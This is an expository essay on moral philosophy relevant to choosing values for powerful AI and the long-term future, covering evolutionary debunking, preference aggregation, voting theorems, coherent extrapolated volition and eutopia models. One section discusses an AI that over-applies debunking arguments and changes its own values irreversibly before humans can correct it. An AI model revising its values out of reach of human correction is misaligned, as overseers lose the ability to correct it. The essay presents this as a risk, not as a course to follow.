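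De Lazari-Radek and Singer could try to require so much certainty that only "agony is bad" qualifies, but many parents are just as certain that they may save their own child before a stranger's.

A hedonist such as Sinhababu would appeal to introspection instead. This defence does seem to separate the belief that pain is bad from the belief that one's own children matter more than other people's, since nobody can learn the second by introspection. Kahane finds it plausible that pain is bad because of how it feels, but he points out that a person can be fully aware of how pain feels while her *belief* that it is bad still comes from natural selection. The appeal to introspection also introduces a source of moral knowledge quite different from the general power of reasoning on which de Lazari-Radek and Singer rely.

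Kahane concludes that their argument works either against both partiality and the badness of pain or against neither. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* makes the same criticism, calling the selective strategy "unstable in both directions".

### Separating morality from well-being

In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued that people did not need to evolve a belief that pain is bad, because pain already motivates them to avoid it. By contrast, they thought the belief that incest is wrong helps some people resist a temptation.

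Jaquet wants to save their case for utilitarianism but rejects this reply. Most people already feel disgust at incest, just as they already dislike pain. A few people are drawn to incest, but a few also seek pain or shun pleasure. So if the reply works for the belief that pain is bad, it also works for the belief that incest is wrong. Selection could also have produced the belief about pain indirectly, by making people dislike pain, which then led them to judge it bad. That judgement would be a by-product of selection but would still come from a process that does not track truth.

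Jaquet's own solution is to be a realist about morality but not about well-being. On his view, torture is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it, but pain is bad for a person because she dislikes it. If selection had made people want pain, it would have been good for them. But selection made them dislike it, and they know what they dislike, so their belief that pain is bad for them is true.

Jaquet offers some independent support for treating judgments about what is good for someone differently from moral judgments. People would have to know what the cult leader Charles Manson wanted and enjoyed to find out whether a life of murder was good for him, but not to judge that the murders were wrong. Jaquet also cites Peter Railton, who thought a conception of someone's good would be intolerably alienated if it had no connection with anything she would find attractive, even when rational and aware.

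But the principle that satisfying people's desires is good for them is supposed to be true whatever anyone wants, so selection might undermine belief in it too. Jaquet thinks selection probably did not produce this belief, because people's desires already move them to act, and some desires, such as a desire for a best friend's partner, may be better left unsatisfied from an evolutionary point of view. He admits that this is speculative. He suggests that people reached the principle by generalising from examples such as pleasure and health. This is a weak defence, because the judgements that pleasure and health are good also came from selection. On his view, those judgements are trustworthy only if the principle is true, so they cannot be independent evidence for it. His position therefore depends mainly on the examples of Manson and the alienated person.

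The solution would also help only some theories of what to optimise for, such as preference theories and forms of hedonism that count any experience a person likes as pleasure. It would not help Hewitt's view that pleasant experiences share a quality that is good in itself.

### Duties, retribution and species

*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) lists several narrower arguments by other philosophers. Joshua Greene argues that judgements based on duties are less justified than those based on consequences. Many people accept diverting a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but object to pushing someone in front of it to save the five. Greene attributes much of the difference to a quick emotional reaction against hands-on violence, which he does not think is a good guide to unfamiliar cases.

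Isaac Wiegman challenges the belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even when punishing them does no further good. He suggests that anger evolved because retaliation had useful effects, such as deterring attacks. If so, the feeling that retribution is valuable apart from its effects is poor evidence that it has such value.

In a later paper (2022), Jaquet argues that people rank humans above other animals largely because of a tribal tendency to favour their own group. Besides the tendency's origins, he can point out that it also encourages racism, which most people now regard as a mistake. This is some evidence that the tendency misleads people. However, it may also encourage loyalty to friends, which most people do not regard as a mistake, so the evidence does not show that everything it influences is wrong.

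### Optimism about humanity's survival

Selective debunking could also affect whether people should want humanity to have a long future at all. Longtermists think that influencing the far future for the better is a moral priority, and many of them work to prevent human extinction. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can, Buhler (2025), in *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*, questions their confidence that survival would be good overall. His reasoning is roughly this:

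1. Whether humanity's survival is good in the long run depends on many uncertain things, which people have to weigh against one another.
2. No argument settles how to weigh them, so people rely on judgement calls, and two well-informed experts could disagree.
3. Optimistic judgement calls may come from selection for beliefs that favour having children, and not from a process that tracks truth.

*Conclusion:* unless optimists have reason to think their judgement calls are reliable, their optimism is unwarranted.

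An earlier post by Buhler, *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, lists some of the uncertainties, including how long people will go on farming animals in miserable conditions, whether they will spread wildlife to other planets, whether digital minds can suffer, and whether another civilisation would take humanity's place. He argues that people who reasoned badly about everyday matters tended to die, but nobody died from misjudging the far future. He adds that he can doubt such intuitions without knowing where they come from, just as people can doubt that aliens are small and green without knowing how that picture arose.

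Buhler describes his argument as valid but not necessarily strong, and he does not think it supports pessimism. Someone who accepts it might end up agnostic.

A commenter on *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* replies that Buhler has no evidence that selection favoured such beliefs, or even that people inherit them. Selection more plausibly favoured wanting sex and caring for children than particular views about population ethics. Many people also think that creating happy people is neither good nor bad, which would be surprising if selection had strongly favoured the belief that more people are better.

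The commenter adds that anyone could tell a similar story about the opposite view. Pessimism about the far future might have led people to focus on their own families, and agnosticism would have saved them mental effort. Buhler answers that the pessimists he has in mind care about distant generations but would prefer them not to exist, an attitude that seems less likely to help anyone reproduce. The commenter replies that a belief's effect on reproduction depends on circumstances, and that optimists today might be so busy preventing extinction that they have fewer children than pessimists.

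The commenter is right that Buhler needs evidence, but it need not show that our ancestors held views about the far future. Jaquet's point about by-products applies here too, since a fear of death or a love of children could influence how people judge questions their ancestors never considered. The strength of that influence would still matter. Suppose selection inclines people to optimism, so that a careful person has a 90 per cent chance of judging survival good if it is good and a 60 per cent chance if it is bad. Someone who starts at 50 per cent and learns of one such favourable judgement should become 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60 per cent, confident that survival is good, so the bias weakens the judgement as evidence without making it worthless.

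Another commenter objects that banning judgement calls would lead to total scepticism, much as Vavova objects to debunkers in general. Buhler replies that he is asking only whether these particular judgements are reliable. That is a fair question, but an optimist could ask the same about the judgements behind agnosticism.

### Choosing values for an AI system

Dale and Saad consider what debunking arguments mean for people who have to choose values for powerful AI systems. They think much depends on how many values an argument affects, whether people can correct those values, and how large the error is.

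An argument against *all* human values would be the most threatening. Designers could not escape it by telling the AI to follow the true moral theory, because choosing that instruction is also a value judgement. But it is also the least plausible argument, and rejecting it may be more reasonable than giving up so many beliefs at once. If a narrower argument leads designers to stop trusting the belief that humans matter more than AIs, they still need some other way to compare the two.

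If designers can correct a value, they can give the AI the corrected version. Otherwise, they might rely on values that the evolutionary argument does not affect, or use the AI only where the doubtful value makes no difference. A slightly wrong value may still produce tolerable results, but a badly wrong one could lead to a moral catastrophe.

Designers cannot avoid these problems just by building an AI that does what people want, because people might want it to take the origins of their values into account, or to defer to experts who do. Adopting constructivism does not always avoid them either. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong but would give up this belief after learning how it evolved. On a simple constructivist theory, the facts about evolution would then be evidence against her belief.

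An AI might also apply a sound argument too widely. Dale and Saad suggest that after accepting Jaquet's argument about species, it might reject justified beliefs about the importance of friends and family. They therefore think it is better for an AI to change its values too little in response to debunking arguments than too much, provided people can correct it later. A mistaken change could make a safe AI dangerous, and an AI that was already dangerous would need more than good responses to these arguments to become safe.

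This caution can make sense even when an argument is probably sound, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the argument has a 90 per cent chance of being sound. If it is sound, an AI that keeps its old values until people correct them loses 50 units of value. If it is unsound, an AI that changes its values at once does irreversible damage worth 1,000 units. The expected loss is 0.9 × 50 = 45 from waiting and 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 from changing at once. But if nobody ever corrected the old values and they did 1,000 units of damage, the expected loss from waiting would be 0.9 × 1,000 = 900. The case for caution therefore depends on people being able and willing to correct the AI's values.

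### What a selective argument has to show

Rejecting a value because of its evolutionary origins requires evidence that selection shaped it. A story about how the value might have helped our ancestors is not enough, because people can invent such stories for almost any belief. Kahane is equally suspicious of confident claims that evolution could *not* explain something, and notes that writers' opinions on these questions tend to match the moral views they already held. Better evidence would be that the value appears in nearly every society, develops early in childhood, and has parallels in related species. Concern for relatives does well by these standards, unlike optimism about the next million years.

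Anyone making this argument must also show that selection would have favoured the value whether or not it was correct. This is fairly easy to show for concern for relatives, which Street's adaptive link account explains without assuming any moral truth. Realists who appeal to a third factor will reply that selection can lead people to true beliefs without tracking the truth. If they are right, their reply may protect partiality as well as the belief that pain is bad. The argument would be stronger with evidence that the same tendency often leads people into error, as Jaquet offers for tribalism.

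Finally, the argument works only if the value it keeps has a better source than the value it rejects. It is not enough that selection would not have favoured the value it keeps, because selection would not have favoured the belief that everyone ought to starve either. Kahane adds that beliefs without an evolutionary explanation may have other causes unrelated to truth, such as their usefulness to society. Belief in universal benevolence, for example, may owe much of its appeal to religious teaching.

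De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore need a positive reason to accept universal benevolence. They might argue that nothing about a person's own pain makes it matter more than a stranger's equally bad pain. Anyone can assess that argument without knowing how egoism evolved, and if it is sound, it already counts against egoism. If the two principles still seem equally well supported, as Sidgwick thought, the evolutionary explanation of egoism could give a reason to favour benevolence. It can do so only if the appeal of benevolence does not come from an equally unreliable source.

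## Whether widely held preferences justify a value

Almost everyone wants to be happy and to avoid pain, and people often take this as a reason to think happiness is good. But agreement can support a conclusion in different ways. When ten doctors independently diagnose measles, their agreement is evidence that the patient has it. When English speakers all call the same animals dogs, their agreement is what makes the word correct. When friends vote on a restaurant, the vote is a fair way to choose, even if the food turns out to be bad. An appeal to widely held preferences could work in any of these ways, and each faces different objections.

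### Mill's argument from desire

The Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill treated desire as evidence. Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), argued roughly as follows:

1. The only evidence that something is desirable is that people actually desire it, just as the only proof that something is visible is that people see it.
2. Each person desires their own happiness, so each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together.
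3. People desire nothing for its own sake except happiness and the things that have become part of their happiness.

*Conclusion:* happiness is the only final good.

Moore's chapter on hedonism in *Principia Ethica* contains the standard objection to the first premise. "Visible" means "able to be seen", but "desirable" means "worth desiring". If people see a ship, it must be visible, but people can desire revenge without revenge being worth desiring.

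Moore's objection would defeat a proof, but Mill wrote that ultimate ends cannot be proved in the ordinary sense, and he called desire the "sole evidence" that something is desirable. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill's Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) suggests the more modest reading that if happiness were not desirable, all of humanity would have made the same huge mistake, which seems implausible. Sayre-McCord's *Mill's "Proof" of the Principle of Utility* (2001) also defends Mill. It interprets him as holding that people who desire something experience it as good, much as people who look at a ripe tomato experience it as red. On this reading, such experiences are evidence about their objects, though other evidence can outweigh them.

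Sidgwick objected to the second premise. Even if each person desires their own happiness, it does not follow that anyone desires the general happiness, so Mill seems to lack the evidence he asked for. Mill explained elsewhere that he meant only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, then the sum must be a good. Whether this helps depends on what people see as good when they desire something. In Sayre-McCord's example, someone who wants a cake may see the cake itself as good, or only their own *getting* it. If people see the happiness they desire as good in itself, they have reason to think anyone's happiness is good, but an egoist will say that he sees only his own getting it as good.

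The third premise causes the most trouble for anyone looking for a single value. Mill knew that misers want money for its own sake and good people want virtue for its own sake. He answered that money and virtue had become parts of these people's happiness. But if happiness includes whatever anyone comes to want for its own sake, people who all want happiness may want very different things. If happiness means only pleasure, the premise looks false, because a dying mother may want her children to thrive after her death even though she won't be there to enjoy it. Sayre-McCord himself does not accept the psychological claims that Mill needs here.

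### When a crowd is good evidence

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how much evidence agreement can provide. He imagined judges voting on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct however they vote. Each judge has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others. Condorcet's jury theorem states that the majority's chance of being right then increases with the size of the group and approaches certainty.

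Suppose there are three judges, each right 55 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.55³ ≈ 0.17, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 ≈ 0.41, so the majority is right about 57 per cent of the time. For *n* judges who are each right with probability *p*, the chance of a correct majority is the sum of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

for every *k* greater than *n* ÷ 2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* judges from *n*.

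| Number of judges | Each right 45% of the time | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 51% | 55% |
| 101 | 16% | 58% | 84% |
| 9,999 | Almost 0% | 98% | Almost 100% |

Small differences in individual skill greatly affect how many judges are needed for a reliable majority. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a majority will be correct more than 80 per cent of the time with 71 judges who are each right 55 per cent of the time, but it takes 1,771 judges if each is right only 51 per cent of the time.

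If the theorem applied to values, the agreement of eight billion people would be overwhelming evidence for a value if people were slightly more often right than wrong, and overwhelming evidence against it if they were slightly more often wrong than right. Doctors can find out how often they are right by comparing their diagnoses with laboratory tests. Nobody has a similar test for beliefs about final value, so anyone who claims that most people are good judges of it will probably have to rely on moral beliefs that other people dispute.

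The judges also have to be independent. If 100 of them copy the first, the group is right 55 per cent of the time, as often as one judge. Even judges who never speak to each other can make the same mistake. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer in a security video. Most jurors will convict him, however many there are.

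Suppose all the judges share evidence that is helpful in three quarters of cases and misleading in the rest. Each judge is right 60 per cent of the time when the evidence is helpful and 40 per cent of the time when it is misleading, which is 55 per cent overall (0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.55). A majority of 101 such judges is right about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent if their judgements were fully independent. Adding more judges can never raise this above 75 per cent, because the majority in a large group is almost always wrong when the evidence misleads. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that larger groups are often more reliable but that even huge ones are not infallible.

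People's moral beliefs share many causes. Natural selection gave everyone similar desires. If it would have done so whether or not the things desired were good, the agreement of eight billion people is no stronger evidence that they are good than one person's judgement. Pressure to conform has a similar effect. Forethought's examples include the Mormons' change of mind about polygamy, the countries that abolished slavery under British pressure, the many peoples who changed religion after conquest, and the democratic values that Germany and Japan embraced after the Second World War. Some of these changes were clearly good, but the people who now approve of them did not all reach that view independently. People have also done little moral reflection so far, so their views may not yet have had time to diverge.

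### What people around the world agree about

Agreement between societies with different histories should be better evidence than agreement within one village. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019), an anthropological study, looked for such agreement in the records of 60 societies. The researchers theorised that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation, and predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly, and respecting other people's property.

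Curry and colleagues searched more than 600 ethnographic documents for these behaviours and recorded whether the people described considered them good, bad or neutral. In an invented example from Big Think, a man gives up his own comfort to look after his sister's sick children, and others in his tribe praise him. The researchers would count this as approval of helping family. They report that every moral judgement they found of these behaviours was positive. They found most of the seven moral rules in most of the societies, about equally often in every region.

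One society appeared to be an exception because people there admired a certain kind of stealing. Godfrey (2024), in *Universals of Morality (without God)*, quotes Whitehouse's explanation that the theft was a courageous way to assert dominance, so people put bravery ahead of respect for property. This may be right, but it also shows how two societies can accept the same seven rules and disagree about what to do. Someone who wants a value function needs to know how much bravery counts relative to respect for property, and the study does not measure this.

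Other research suggests that people's priorities among values differ considerably between societies. Curry and colleagues describe an earlier survey in which students and teachers from 20 countries rated 56 values. Benevolence, tradition, conformity and universalism were nearly universal. But people in communal societies gave more weight to tradition, conformity and benevolence, while those in societies built more on contracts gave more weight to universalism, stimulation and directing their own lives.

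A ProSocial World article (2018) on the 60-society study claims that everyone agrees it is right to promote the common good. This goes beyond the evidence, because people who approve of helping their own group may care little about outsiders, and helping the group sometimes means fighting them. The seven rules are mainly rules for living together, which hedonists and preference theorists both have reason to follow. If the researchers' theory is correct, societies agree because they all faced similar problems of cooperation, which explains the agreement well without supposing that anyone perceived a moral truth.

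*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018), the largest study of moral choices across countries, found both agreement and disagreement. The researchers built a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and someone is bound to die. In one scenario, described in Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*, the car might have to kill either three elderly pedestrians or two adults and a child inside it. About 2.3 million people made 40 million decisions, and the researchers analysed the 130 countries with at least 100 participants. In general, people preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But the researchers also found three large clusters of countries with different patterns of choices. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the cluster that includes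 many East Asian countries.

The participants chose to visit the website, so they may not represent their countries, and a larger sample recruited the same way would not fix this. Their choices also reveal little about final value. A hedonist and a preference theorist could both save the child because she has more years left, even though they disagree about what makes those years good.

### Whether wanting something makes it good

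A subjectivist need not worry about whether people are good judges. If a future is good because it satisfies people's preferences, those preferences do not have to match any other fact. A poll would then be more like asking English speakers what they call a dog than asking doctors for a diagnosis.

Finding out what people want is still difficult. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, points out that someone who picks one option over another may be expressing a deep commitment, following a whim, copying other people or misunderstanding the choice. Gabriel adds that many different sets of goals could explain the same behaviour, and that everyday choices reveal little about rare situations such as emergencies. The same problem applies to choosing between a galaxy of bliss and a galaxy of completed projects, which nobody has ever had to do.

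Even knowing people's preferences perfectly would not settle which ones to satisfy. Some people want to see others suffer. Suppose 10,000 spectators each mildly want to watch a man be humiliated. Each of their preferences counts for 1 unit, and his preference to avoid it counts for 5,000. Adding up the preferences favours humiliating him. The economist John Harsanyi, who thought morality should satisfy people's preferences, proposed leaving out hostile ones, such as those arising from sadism or envy.

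This seems right, but it is hard to explain why sadism should not count if we appeal only to what people want. A subjectivist can answer that most people, on reflection, would want society to ignore malice, and in many societies that is probably true. But persecution has often been popular, and Gabriel notes that, according to Hume, a person can be fully informed and reason well about means while pursuing any goal, including harming others.

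#### Preferences that adapt to injustice

People also learn to want what they can get. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people who have lived with misfortune and little hope may accept deprivation more easily than people raised in better circumstances. A woman whose family never let her go to school may tell an interviewer that she does not want to read. If satisfied preferences are all that matters, her family could improve her life just as well by discouraging her ambitions as by paying for her education.

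Not every adaptation is a problem. A runner with bad knees may take up chess and come to love it, and nobody thinks she should keep longing to run. She has adjusted to something no one could change, while the woman who cannot read has adjusted to how other people treated her. A subjectivist needs some account of what people owe each other to explain why this difference matters. Alternatively, the subjectivist could appeal to what the woman would want if she had experienced both lives. That may well give the right answer about reading, but idealised preferences have the difficulties that Sobel and Carlsmith described.

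#### Preferences that do not exist yet

The problem is worse for anyone planning the distant future, because present choices will influence what later people want. Suppose one planner creates a civilisation of people who want only bliss, and another creates one of people who love demanding projects. Each civilisation gets what it wants and would vote unanimously for its own way of life, so their approval cannot show which the planners should have created.

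Forethought raises the possibility of digital minds designed to enjoy servitude and never complain. If preferences determine how good a future is, a society of such minds might be nearly ideal. A subjectivist who finds this horrifying could let present people's preferences decide which minds to create, since most people today would probably reject such a society. But then the values of people alive now would determine what is good for everyone who comes later, and by the same reasoning people in 1700 could have claimed that authority over us.

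### Choosing fairly between conflicting preferences

Even if agreement neither reveals nor creates a correct value, people who disagree still have to make some decisions together. They can vote, but even three voters can produce a puzzling result. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl are choosing between a world of bliss, a world of completed projects, and a world like ours but without disease or poverty.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
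|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Bliss | Projects | No disease or poverty |
| Ben | Projects | No disease or poverty | Bliss |
| Carl | No disease or poverty | Bliss | Projects |

Ann and Carl prefer bliss to projects. Ann and Ben prefer projects to a world without disease or poverty. Ben and Carl prefer that world to bliss. So the group's preferences go round in a circle, even though each voter's are consistent. If the three vote first between two futures and then between the winner and the third, the third will win, so whoever sets the order of voting decides the outcome.

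The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the difficulty is not confined to majority voting. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), he considered rules that turn individual rankings of at least three options into one ranking for a group of two or more people. He proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and transitive ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
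- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the group always follows.

Majority voting violates the first condition because it can produce a cycle. A points system avoids cycles but violates the third condition. Suppose each voter gives 2 points to their first choice and 1 to their second. Three voters rank bliss first, projects second and a world without disease or poverty last. Two rank projects first, a world without disease or poverty second and bliss last. Projects beat bliss by 7 points to 6. If the last two voters move bliss to second place, bliss wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about whether bliss is better than projects.

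Fair voting can still be possible in practice despite Arrow's theorem. If an odd number of voters are deciding how much of a galaxy to leave wild, and each prefers amounts closer to their own ideal, majority voting will not produce a cycle. But the most basic disagreements about value may not fit on a single scale like this.

#### Adding up strength of preference

Arrow's rules use only rankings, so they ignore how strongly people want things. Harsanyi used more information. In 1955 he proved a theorem about a planner who ranks gambles on behalf of a group. It assumes that the planner and each member of the group rank gambles consistently, according to the usual rules of expected value, and that the planner is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in the group is. The planner's value function must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, the numbers that represent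 their preferences:

*V* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

The theorem does not determine the weights, and each person's utilities have no natural unit. Suppose Ann assigns a utility of 1 to bliss and 0 to projects, and Ben does the reverse. With equal weights, the two futures tie. But 0 and 10 represent Ben's preferences just as well, because multiplying all his utilities by ten changes none of his choices. With those numbers and the same weights, projects win by 10 to 1.

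To choose between these sums, the planner must know whether Ben wants projects more strongly than Ann wants bliss. Harsanyi thought people could make such comparisons by imagining themselves in someone else's place, with that person's tastes. Parents do something similar when they decide which of two tired children should have the only bed. It would be much harder to compare a human's preferences with those of a bat, or of an artificial mind unlike anything alive today.

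The planner could instead set everyone's worst option at 0 and best at 1, but this gives a man's slight preference for tea over coffee the same weight as a woman's choice between life and death. Gabriel observes that maximising also ignores distributive justice. Maximising the sum would mean giving 100 units to one person and none to another rather than 49 to each.

### Who has a say

Any method of combining preferences needs a list of whose preferences to combine. A vote cannot settle this on its own, because someone must first decide who may vote. If only slaveholders vote on whether slaves' preferences count, a large majority for "no" does not make the decision fair.

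Animals cannot vote or answer surveys, but many seem to want food, company and freedom from pain. Forethought estimates that people slaughter about 200 million chickens every day. Even if a chicken's interests counted for only a thousandth of a person's, that would be equivalent to killing 200,000 people a day.

Future people may greatly outnumber those alive now. If eight billion people live at any one time, for 80 years each, about 100 trillion people will live over the next million years, and those alive today will make up less than 0.01 per cent of them. Planners cannot ask future people what they want. Gabriel notes that if planners consult only present people, the interests of future people will count only as far as present people care about them.

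Dale and Saad mention the broader option of satisfying the preferences of all moral patients, meaning all beings whose interests matter morally. This avoids excluding anyone arbitrarily, but people disagree about which beings qualify. If each digital mind had a vote, someone could also win any election by making enough copies of one that agreed with him. Giving all the copies one vote between them would prevent this, but would be unfair to copies that had since lived very different lives.

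### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, partly in an attempt to overcome difficulties like these, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. To explain "volition", he described someone choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. She picks box A because she thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In a sense, she wants box B, and her volition is to have it.

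The AI would extrapolate each person's volition as if people had also "grown up farther together". It would then act only where those volitions agree. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need more agreement to do something than to refrain from it. He meant the process to be a starting point that people could later replace, not a permanent government.

The proposal would strengthen each way that agreement might support a value. People with better information and more time to think should be better judges of whatever moral facts there are. A subjectivist can ignore preferences that people would abandon if they understood them, possibly including many that come from ignorance, addiction or oppression. As a way of deciding, the proposal treats everyone's volition alike and doesn't let one group of programmers impose their own morality.

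It still assumes a good deal:

- **Each person has a definite volition.** If different ways of reflecting would lead someone to different volitions, as Carlsmith thinks they might, the AI must choose between them or treat each as possible.
- **People's volitions agree enough to be useful.** If they disagree about bliss and completed projects, the AI will have no instruction on the choice that matters most to an optimiser. If it had to choose anyway, it would need a rule for combining conflicting preferences, and Arrow's theorem would apply to any rule that used only rankings.
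- **Better-informed people would be kinder.** Some sadists might remain sadists, as Hume's view allows. A large enough group of them could also agree with one another.
- **Humans are the right group to start with.** Yudkowsky's answer is that if animals or other minds should count, people's extrapolated volitions will include concern for them. This is reassuring only if humans would reach that conclusion.

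The jury theorem suggests another weakness. The AI would use one method to extrapolate billions of people, so any bias in that method would affect them all. If it exposed everyone to the same persuasive but mistaken argument, they might all accept it, and their agreement would be no more reliable than the method. Having people grow up together, as Yudkowsky wishes, would make agreement more likely but their judgements less independent. An AI could check for this by using several very different methods, and act only on conclusions they share, though it would probably have fewer conclusions to act on.

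### Legitimacy without truth

One can defend agreement as a basis for decisions without claiming that it reveals or creates the correct value. Gabriel draws on the American political philosopher John Rawls, who thought reasonable people would go on disagreeing about how to live. Even if someone discovered the true moral theory, she probably could not convince everyone else with evidence and argument alone. If she built it into a powerful technology anyway, she would be imposing her values on them, which Gabriel considers a form of domination even if those values are correct.

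Rawls suggested looking for principles that people can accept for different reasons. One person may support a ban on torture because she thinks human life is sacred, and another because he thinks the ban reduces suffering. Gabriel thinks human rights come closest to this kind of support, with justifications in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But people agree more widely about rights against violence than about rights to goods such as health care. Rights against violence forbid some ways of treating people but leave most choices about the long-term future open.

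Some apparent agreement is also shallow. Gabriel cites a review that found 84 AI ethics documents converging on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but giving them different meanings. More of the documents came from companies than from any other source, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented.

For cases where people disagree, Rawls proposed asking what principles they would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks people behind the veil would want powerful technologies to be safe and under some human control, and might insist that the worst-off benefit most. A hedonist behind the veil would not know that she was a hedonist, so she could not design the rules to favour pleasure. She would have reason to choose rules that allow several ways of life, in case hers turned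 out to be unpopular.

This is a strong case for sharing power over the future, but it relies on the moral claim that people are free and equal. A king who believes God chose him to rule will reject that claim and the authority of a fair vote over him. The defender of legitimacy can accept this, since people can agree on her claim much more easily than on a complete theory of what is good. A hedonist and a preference theorist can agree that neither should rule the other. If the hedonist then loses a fair vote about a distant galaxy, she can accept the result while still believing the majority chose the worse future.

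## Whether to optimise for one value that may be wrong

Suppose the hedonist wins the vote instead and gains control of every galaxy. She might reason that because pleasure is the only final good, she should produce as much of it as possible. Someone who believes in rights would object to that step, but a simpler problem is that she may be wrong about pleasure. If she is 60 per cent confident in hedonism and 40 per cent confident in preference-satisfaction theory, by her own estimate there is a 40 per cent chance that filling the galaxies with pleasure wastes almost all of them. She has less protection against error than a health minister, who still does a lot of good even if he is wrong about why health is good. An optimiser will give up everything else for a little more of the one thing she values.

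Her risk depends partly on how much value a good but imperfect future loses.

### A scale for futures

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) measure futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. They define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They call a future "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5, and near-best, or a "eutopia", if it scores above 0.9.

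A future has value *p* if it is as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. A future with a value of 0.4 may be wonderful for everyone in it, but a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better, because its value is 0.5.

This makes high scores harder to reach than they sound. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time are free and wonderfully happy, nature thrives, and animals hardly suffer. They ask whether a guarantee of this future would be better than a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of their essay, they say their intuitions strongly favour the guaranteed utopia, but conclude that these intuitions are mistaken.

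The scale works only if the ranking of gambles is complete and transitive. It also requires two further assumptions:

- **Independence.** If A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and some third outcome is better than a coin toss between B and that outcome.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If Raz's graduate is right that she cannot rank law against music, her case is a counterexample to completeness. *No Easy Eutopia* calls completeness "a very substantive assumption" in a footnote. Even someone who accepts the scale may think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives.

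### How one flaw could lose most of the value

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that people with many moral views already have reason to see the present world as a catastrophe. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, cosmopolitans to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases, and socialists to extreme inequality. A rich society could still go disastrously wrong, perhaps without its people noticing. It might own digital minds as it owns software, or give them the vote and soon find that they outnumbered humans and controlled everything. It might also ban the most valuable experiences, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs.

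To show how a single mistake could matter so much, Moorhouse and MacAskill offer a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. Each factor independently takes a random value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. One of their examples has six factors:

0.94 × 0.98 × 0.03 × 0.89 × 0.99 × 0.87 ≈ 0.021

The six scores average 0.78, but the one score of 0.03 reduces their product to about 0.02. Raising that score to 0.9 would increase the product to about 0.64.

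With five factors, the mean value is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03. Three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, and a future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48. If we treat 0.48 as the best feasible result, the average future is worth about 7 per cent of that, and only about 1.5 per cent of futures are worth more than half of it.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions that value is the product of the five factors and that the factors are independent. The table shows the results if value is instead the average of the factors, or if the factors always rise and fall together, for example because a society's wisdom determines how well it does on all of them.

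| Model with five factors | Futures worth more than half of one at the 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|
| Product of independent factors | About 1.5% |
| Product of factors that always match | About 13% |
| Average of independent factors | About 69% |

Multiplying makes sense for some pairs of factors, plausibly. A hedonist would see little value in a vast civilisation where nobody feels pleasure. But friendship may still be worth a great deal in a world without great art, so someone who believes in several goods could reasonably add the values of those two.

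### Why the target may be narrow

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue for a narrow target without using the toy model. They start with *linear* views, on which twice the resources can produce twice the value. By their estimate, humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Common-sense utopia, which stays in our solar system, would achieve even less. On a linear view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction as the alternative, is therefore more than 100,000 times as valuable as a guarantee of common-sense utopia.

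A linear view would require people to use all the galaxies and find the most valuable use of each, because the best experiences may be far better than ordinary good ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, though they suspect he exaggerated. They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is modest evidence, since intensity is not the same as value and people may misremember it.

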